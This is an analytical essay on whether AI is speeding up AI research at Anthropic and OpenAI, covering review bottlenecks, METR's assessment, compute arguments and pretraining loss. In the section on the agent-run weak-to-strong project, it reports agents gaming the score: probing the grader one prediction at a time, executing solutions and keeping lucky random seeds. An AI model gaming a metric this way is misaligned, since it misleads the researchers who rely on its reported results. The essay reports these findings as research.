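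- How much shorter AI-written and older hand-written code become when a model deletes every line it can without changing what the program does. The difference would give a direct estimate of wordiness.
- How much merged code goes into research and how much into products, and how much of each anybody still uses after three months.
- How output has changed for the same people over time, with the median as well as the mean.

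The hardest thing to measure would be value. Usage counts would undervalue a script that someone ran once but that saved a month of work, so experienced researchers would have to judge a sample of the code without knowing who or what wrote it.

Anthropic has let METR examine some internal evidence. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Even unredacted, much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

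Another approach is to time people on a fixed research task instead of counting code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Writing more code doesn't in itself improve the result, because only the script's running time counts. But the pilot compares the two models with each other, not with working unaided, and the participants didn't choose the problem themselves.

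## Which parts of AI research stay slow when coding becomes fast?

If one step of a job becomes faster, the whole job speeds up by less, because the other steps still take time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of the total time that the step used to take, and s the factor by which it has become faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

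`S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]`

Suppose coding takes up half of a research project (p = 0.5) and AI makes it ten times faster (s = 10). The project now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Making coding a hundred times faster would raise the project's speed-up only to 1.98. The speed-up can never reach 2, because the other half of the project still takes as long as before.

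The other steps may even take longer than before, since faster coding leaves more code to check. In this invented ten-week project, doubling the time spent on review removes a good part of the gain:

| Step | Before AI (weeks) | Coding ten times faster | Coding ten times faster, review twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviewing code | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
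| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Amdahl's law gives the time for a single project whose steps happen in order. A researcher waiting for an experiment can start another project, so a team may finish more than twice as many projects a year. But this only works if the slow step can handle more work. For example, if there are only enough computers for one project's experiments, three projects can't run theirs at the same time.

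### Review and verification

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its staff produced more code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Customers told the company that they had the same problem and skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely. Fiona Fung of the Claude Code team said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but verification, review and security did.

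Another software company, Assembled, has published figures for the delay in *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026). The company's engineers felt much faster after they adopted coding agents, and they opened more pull requests, but the company merged only slightly more. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and some engineers had dozens of changes waiting.

Anthropic's main response was to have Claude review nearly every pull request. Several agents examine each change, taking about 20 minutes on average. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system found problems in 31% of changes under 50 lines and in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per change in the larger group. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. The true error rate may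 be higher, because busy engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it, and the figure doesn't count bugs that Claude missed.

Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on old code changes. It estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That would have been a real improvement, since all these bugs had passed the checks of the time, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the old code. Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, so the author and the reviewer may be more likely to miss the same mistakes.

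When Anthropic introduced the system, a person still had to approve every change. Cat Wu told Willison that by July, automated review was increasingly the only review for the outer layers of Claude Code. Fung still wants people to review legal questions, security-sensitive code and product design. Assembled has also built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes by itself. Both companies have relieved the bottleneck partly by accepting less human review. This saves a lot of time, but a change may cause trouble before anyone has read it.

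### Experiments still take time

Even after a reviewer establishes that an experiment's code works, somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether the idea improves a model. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that a team can now write scripts and fix failures in hours instead of days, but still needs computers, electricity and clean data to test anything.

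How much faster coding speeds up an experiment depends on how long the experiment takes to run. Suppose an experiment takes three days to write, and AI cuts this to 0.3 days. If the run takes two hours, the whole experiment becomes about eight times faster. If the run takes a week, the total falls from 10 days to 7.3, which is only 1.4 times faster.

Researchers may also have to wait for computers to become free. A company can shorten the wait by buying more chips or taking some away from customers. Forecasters disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent progress came from extra research compute. Adding chips speeds up a single long training run only to a point, because each step builds on the one before. And if the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, the two can't run at the same time.

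A training run takes just as long when its code is written faster, though more efficient code can shorten it. Anthropic gives each new model a script that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the script run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as gains in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original script was. Companies have probably already removed much of the waste from the code for their most expensive runs.

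Because of limits like these, a company's research speeds up less than its researchers do. In his July note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast.

### Choosing the next step

Faster coding also makes it harder to decide what to work on. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It believes people are still better than AI at research judgement, which includes choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

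To measure part of this skill, Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

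Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time, about 17 more of the 129 moments. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages aren't evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This was a check on the judge, since a judge biased toward Claude's answers would have preferred them here too. Assuming both sets of moments were representative, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win half of all comparisons only if researchers took a wrong turn about two thirds of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how often they do.

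The judge also had information that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have failed too. This problem affects old and new models alike, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either percentage alone. The rise suggests that models are getting better at small decisions within an investigation. The test didn't include bigger decisions, such as which investigation should get a month on the company's computers.

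### A research project run by agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents made many more of the decisions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker model. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

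The researchers used two small public models, one as the weak teacher and one as the strong student. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

`PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)`

The best score is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% after learning from the teacher has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

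Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, each with its own copy of the tools, and could share findings on a forum. They came up with ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the results and reached a PGR of 0.97. Together they worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

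The comparison favored the agents. They had several times as many working hours as the two researchers, who were adapting old methods and not trying to invent new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' versions of those methods. Still, the result is impressive for $22 an hour, and several of the approaches that worked were ones the researchers had expected to fail.

People had also made the problem suitable for agents by choosing a question with a numerical score and models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. They gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of method, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

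The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had foreseen:

- On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so it didn't need the teacher.
- On a set of coding problems, agents ran the proposed solutions to see which ones worked.
- Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. By changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, they could work out the correct answer to a test question.
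- Some tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever happened to score best.

The researchers used the chat dataset for the main experiment because it was harder to game. They also tested two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding data. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on maths.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they didn't set it up well enough. But the agents' methods also tend to rely on peculiarities of the models and data the agents used to find them, which is a serious problem if small experiments are supposed to save time on large ones.

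Anthropic later had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks that test for common failings such as deception and sycophancy. The best method against deception still helped on a model 4.5 times as large. This result is more encouraging, although the larger model was also small.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in research like theirs is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. They question whether agents need good research taste, because an agent that tries enough different things can keep whatever scores best. This is reasonable when a run takes two hours. It would be a very expensive way to choose among ideas that each need a month on thousands of chips, so judgement matters most where research compute is scarce.

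### What staff forget, or never learn

People can only supervise agents well if they understand the work. In Anthropic's August 2025 interviews, some staff worried that they were losing this understanding. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of irrelevant documents and code, which taught them how the whole system worked, but that Claude now takes them straight to the problem.

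Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on Claude. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever but dangerous in a way that only someone with experience would have noticed. A senior engineer said they would worry more if they were early in their career, because they had learned to recognise a good answer by doing the work the hard way.

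Staff also ask each other fewer questions. One said 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. By May 2026, one employee was describing Claude's help as "a lost bid for human collaboration", because small favours between colleagues had helped them keep track of one another's work.

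Another employee told colleagues that everything is automated on good days, but that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." Lost understanding could slow research down on those bad days, because an engineer who didn't write the code, and may never have read it, needs longer to find a fault that Claude can't find. A few such days could use up much of the time saved in an ordinary week.

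Some people at Anthropic don't share these worries. One engineer thought that trying out ideas more quickly had helped them learn. Another admitted that their skills were fading but said they no longer needed those skills and could get them back. Some colleagues occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

The interviews show that the worry is real, but nobody measured anyone's skills. Anthropic could test this fairly easily by timing engineers every six months as they diagnose faults without AI in systems they are responsible for. It could also check whether incidents that Claude fails to resolve last longer than they used to.

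### Will these limits hold?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held its workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and published the report in January 2026. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected AI to automate most AI research quickly and become very capable. The other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed, and described four possibilities:

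| Possibility | What happens to the slow steps | What people would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over one after another, and faster progress soon removes any new bottleneck | Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, while people understand less and less of the research |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of them, but the extra research doesn't improve models enough to keep the process going | Automation keeps rising while capabilities level off |
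| Amdahl's law | Some stay with people, such as devising new research programmes or running data centres | Coding and experiments speed up a great deal, overall progress much less |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but researchers stay busy with tasks they didn't have before |

Optimists and sceptics can both explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once somebody fixed them. When AI takes over more tasks, optimists expect the rest to be automated faster. Sceptics reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means reaching the harder ones sooner.

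Toner and colleagues suggest watching whom AI companies hire and how they use their compute. A company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring more research scientists would probably expect to automate engineering but not judgement. If it used more of its research compute for experiments designed by AI, that would show that its managers trusted the models' choices. Outsiders could also watch how quickly models advance from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting strategy. But tests of the last two were lacking, and clear evidence about them might arrive only shortly before AI could do everything.

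When Anthropic's staff sped up coding, code review soon became the new limit, and automated review then eased it within months. The new limit fits the view that bottlenecks last, while its quick easing fits the view that they give way. Anthropic mostly expects bottlenecks to give way. It argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. It also says it has not yet seen progress slow on any capability it can measure.

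The April project supports that argument for questions whose answers can be scored easily and reliably. It gives weaker support for other questions, where people still have to decide what counts as success and whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale. These decisions and long training runs are the limits most likely to last. Human review seems less likely to last, because companies can choose to skip it.

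*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year. This is the best-informed judgement available, since METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much slack METR saw in each.

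## Are the models improving faster, and how much of that is due to AI?

AI can make researchers much more productive without making the models improve any faster, for example if the extra experiments have to wait for computers. So the pace of model progress, meaning how fast a developer's models improve on a fixed measure of capability, needs separate evidence. In November 2026 METR published its assessment of progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both show models improving much faster than before, but it is less clear how much of the speedup is due to AI.

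### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes data on reinforcement learning and pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it worked largely from results Anthropic supplied.

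METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether any findings depended heavily on it. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more hardware), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The main evidence left for outsiders to examine is a set of benchmark scores.

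### How one number can summarise many benchmarks

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI created the original index to put many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, because a single benchmark can't track progress for long. Early models fail nearly all of a benchmark's questions and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly, so it separates models well only for a short time.

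The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve:

`expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a × (C − D))]`

If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better should score 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so a model can be placed on the scale even if it has scores for only some of the benchmarks. Epoch's published scale gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026.

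"Twice as fast" is less exact than it sounds, because the size of a step on this scale depends on the formula. The comparison holds only if a point gained near the top represents as much improvement as a point gained lower down. The newest models are also hard to place on the scale because they score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much faster?

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

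The result depends partly on newer internal models that the public can't use. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The internal models make that much harder to believe.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It gives two possible explanations:

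- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. Some of the apparent acceleration would then be an error in the starting point, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other models would then do better on popular benchmarks than their general ability deserves, which would make those benchmarks look too easy. Anthropic's gains on them would count for too little, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth.

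The public evidence alone supports 1.4 about as well as 1.9. METR settled on a figure near two after seeing evidence it could not publish, which is a good reason to lean towards the higher number. Its expectations don't seem to have biased it towards that figure, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

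Some news reports described the finding too broadly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely scores on such tasks reflect real-world ability.

### Where the figure of 80% comes from

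METR guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of autumn 2026, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. When the acceleration began in late 2025, other causes probably mattered more. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the models of the time. If METR is right, AI's share must have grown quickly over the following months.

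METR reached its view partly by ruling out training compute as the cause. Bigger training runs produce better models, but Anthropic's runs were already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started to grow faster. METR had internal data on training compute and is confident that this does not explain the acceleration.

Ruling out training compute is not nearly enough to support the 80% figure, and the public can't follow the rest of the argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

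METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the credit for the 80% therefore goes to people working with AI rather than to AI by itself.

### Did Anthropic catch up with an earlier change?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests a cause that doesn't involve coding agents, namely the introduction of reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before they answer, and they learn largely by reinforcement learning. Developers introduced them in the second half of 2024, when the best scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist observes that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began to improve faster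 only in late 2025, by about the same amount.

Perhaps, then, Anthropic simply began large-scale training of this kind later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, and that the industry as a whole has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace. Nobody thought that coding agents had caused the first speedup.

Epoch AI also found that capabilities began to improve faster on three of the four measures it examined, around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index based on programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. These tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

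This explanation fits the timing and METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. But METR was judging what keeps progress fast now, and it had seen Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, so it was well placed to notice if that training was the whole explanation. Outsiders can't tell how carefully METR considered the possibility.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

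In a 28 November reply to METR, Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models themselves (training compute), but not in the computing power used for experiments (research compute).

He uses a formula from Greenblatt's post on the *fourfold* productivity claim for Redwood Research:

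`software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45`

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Labour includes the work of both people and AI. Software progress means better methods and code, and excludes gains from making the training run larger. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. They produce twice as many ideas and scripts, all of which need testing.
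2. An extra chip for experiments is now worth more. Under the formula, its value depends on the ratio of labour to research compute, raised to the power 0.55. Doubling labour makes the chip worth 1.46 times as much as before.
3. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until an extra one is worth no more than it was at the start. That happens when research compute has doubled too.
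4. Doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling research compute multiplies it by 1.37. Together they double it.
5. Measured by the exponents, labour contributed 55% of the gain and research compute 45%. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, which leaves 20% for other causes.

The shares don't depend on the factor of two. They would be the same if AI made researchers five times as productive and research compute also rose fivefold.

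METR's interviews give some support to the idea that Anthropic has been running many more experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats his quotations from them. One researcher said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more.

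None of this establishes how much Anthropic's research compute grew. Tadepalli infers it from what a sensible company would do. AI's share changes considerably if Anthropic did less than that:

| Growth in research compute when researchers become twice as productive | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration, with 20% from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
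| 1.24-fold | 80% | 64% |
| 1.41-fold | 71% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 55% | 44% |

These figures count only growth in research compute beyond what Anthropic would have added without AI.

### What would restore the higher figure?

The most serious objection Tadepalli considers is that each extra chip may cost Anthropic more than the last, because it would have to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled. A company facing such costs would respond to a doubling of productivity by increasing its research compute by only about a fifth.

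That 80% is AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together. With other causes still accounting for 20% of the whole acceleration, AI's share of the whole is the 64% shown in the table. METR's full figure would apply only if research compute had not risen at all in response to AI.

If labour and compute are complements, the company has a stronger reason to keep them in proportion. AI's share of the joint gain then stays below 75%, even if the cost of an extra chip rises fourfold with each doubling. The researcher who was short of compute but no longer short of code seems to have been working under roughly those conditions.

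Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust how it divides its compute. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, because he expects leading developers to think every month about how to divide their compute. He is probably right that they do, but long contracts and promises to customers could still keep them from moving chips as fast as they would like.

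A different formula could also support METR's figure. If labour had an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.55, AI would account for 90% of the joint gain even if research compute grew as fast as labour. Tadepalli finds such a high exponent implausible. Epoch's estimates suggest that developers spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company that spends on each in proportion to what it contributes would have a labour exponent below 0.55.

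The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as AI's contribution. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, because the compute became worth adding only once AI had sped up the researchers. That is reasonable unless Anthropic had planned to add the compute anyway, say because it had raised more money.

The choice matters for policy. If AI labour produced nearly all the acceleration, a limit on research compute might slow a developer only a little. If the acceleration also needed much more research compute, the limit would work better. Tadepalli favours limits of this kind.

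Data on Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025 would settle much of the argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Regular reports would show growth in research compute, which a single snapshot can't.

### How productive would researchers have to be?

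Cotra starts from METR's conclusion that the pace of progress has doubled and works backwards to estimate how much AI is speeding up researchers. Better models come from larger training runs and better software. If each used to supply half of the progress and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

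Software progress depends on labour and on experiments. If these matter equally and research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, with a wide margin either way. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

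The agreement between those two numbers is weak support for either. The staff's estimate is self-reported, and self-reports tend to be too high. Growth in Anthropic's merged code implied a researcher uplift of about 2.8 in the spring, before correcting for wordy or useless code. Models have improved since, but an increase from under 3 to 10 in about half a year would be remarkable.

Tadepalli's argument removes much of this gap. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling or tripling software progress takes an uplift between 3.5 and 7.4 if research compute doesn't increase with labour. The lower number matches the earlier guess by METR's Thomas Kwa. If research compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of two to three is enough. That range leaves out Cotra's allowance for new ideas getting harder to find, so the true requirement is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the estimates of uplift from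 merged code are much easier to reconcile with a doubling of progress if Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence uses a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods for building AI only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text. Pachocki therefore proposes measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

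A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, researchers show it text that it did not see in training and record the probability, p, that it gave to each of the N tokens that actually followed:

`log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)`

This loss is also called the pretraining loss when the model has only been pretrained, and lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, over 45% for recent models, and 47% for the model at 0.76. Small differences in loss can evidently go with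 very large differences in what a model can do.

OpenAI measured the loss of thirteen models on the same text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. These figures exclude OpenAI's newest internal model. The change is surprising because each further reduction of the same size usually takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

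The factor of seven is high partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The factor of seven therefore reflects progress in pretraining, and doesn't mean that OpenAI's models as a whole are improving seven times faster.

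The measurement may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, so the newer models would look worse than they were and some real progress before 2026 would be missing from the record. If the loss had actually fallen twice as fast as recorded in those years, the ratio would be about 3.5 instead of 7.1. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

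But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still yields gains, which seems right even if the exact ratio is wrong.

The record is also hard to explain with reasoning models alone. According to OpenAI, reasoning in text before answering does not reduce a model's perplexity. Reasoning models sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, and its pretraining sped up separately in 2026. A late start on reasoning models may still explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, but something else has clearly changed at OpenAI.

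The loss figures don't show that AI caused the improvement. OpenAI may have used more compute, collected better data or put more of its researchers back on pretraining. METR's check on the growth of training compute covered Anthropic, so it doesn't rule out compute growth as the cause of the falling loss at OpenAI. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests that he expects AI's largest contributions to pretraining to come later.

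### The missing estimate for staff feedback

METR's 80% figure covers everything AI does to speed up Anthropic's research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Much of this would help even if no employee ever reported a fault. A developer could buy coding agents from a competitor, send no feedback, and still build its own models faster. Staff feedback adds to the acceleration only to the extent that it improves the company's tools or models. METR doesn't estimate how much it adds, or how AI's contribution is divided between the stages of training.

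Benchmark scores could miss much of the benefit of feedback from staff and customers, who have complained about agents that lost track of long sessions, ran needless tests or stopped halfway through a job. Fixing these faults makes an agent more useful in daily work but may hardly change its scores on short, well-specified questions.

Pretraining loss is even less sensitive to feedback. It measures a model before post-training and without a harness, so a better system prompt or a better way of summarising old messages doesn't change it. Feedback could lower the loss indirectly by giving OpenAI's researchers a more useful agent for pretraining work. It could also lower the loss if the pretraining data included staff sessions, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does.

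A developer could estimate the effect by recording whether the idea for each change to its training came from staff, customers, or its own tests. It could then train a small model with and without the changes that only staff had suggested, and compare the two versions on real work. Customers would eventually have found some of the faults that staff reported, as they did when Codex began to lose track of long sessions, so the developer would also need to record how much earlier its staff had reported them.

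## Does the loop favour the tasks that AI developers themselves perform?

Staff feedback may also affect which skills a model gains. Engineers at an AI company spend their days working on training code and crashed training runs, so most of the mistakes they report are ones the model makes in AI engineering. If those reports shape the next model, it should improve faster at AI engineering than at accounting or architecture.

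### The argument step by step

1. AI companies' staff get new models first and use them mostly for AI engineering and research, so they notice failures on that work early.
2. They are experts in it. They can tell when an answer is wrong and why, and they work alongside the people who can change the tool or the model.
3. A fix speeds up their own work at once, which gives them a strong reason to make it and a little more time to make the next one.
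4. Experts in other fields give developers less feedback, and give it later.
5. The fixes help with AI work more than they help with other work.
6. Models' skill in AI engineering and research therefore grows faster than their other skills.

The insiders have real but limited advantages. Customers noticed Codex losing track of long sessions before OpenAI saw any sign of the problem in its own staff's usage. Expertise also helps less with research decisions, because it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

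The argument that the loop favours AI developers' own tasks is weakest in assuming that fixes mostly help with AI work. Once OpenAI had trained its models to cope with long sessions, a lawyer with a long set of contracts could benefit as much as a researcher. The lawyer gains nothing, however, when a model gets better at spotting training runs that are about to fail. So the loop could make models unusually good at a few jobs that exist only in AI companies, but fixing most of the problems that staff report improves agents for everyone.

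### Who has made the argument

Toner and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. Part of the "dual advantage" they describe is a "natural spillover" from developers' familiarity with AI research into the models they build. They also say that "last-mile" data may be scarce. Training a model to do a particular job well may require a lot of data from that job, and an AI company can record its own research far more easily than the running of a hospital or a factory. The company could conceivably automate all of its own research and still lack the data to make its models very useful elsewhere. The evidence for the spillover at their workshop was mostly anecdotal, and participants disagreed about how much the missing data would matter.

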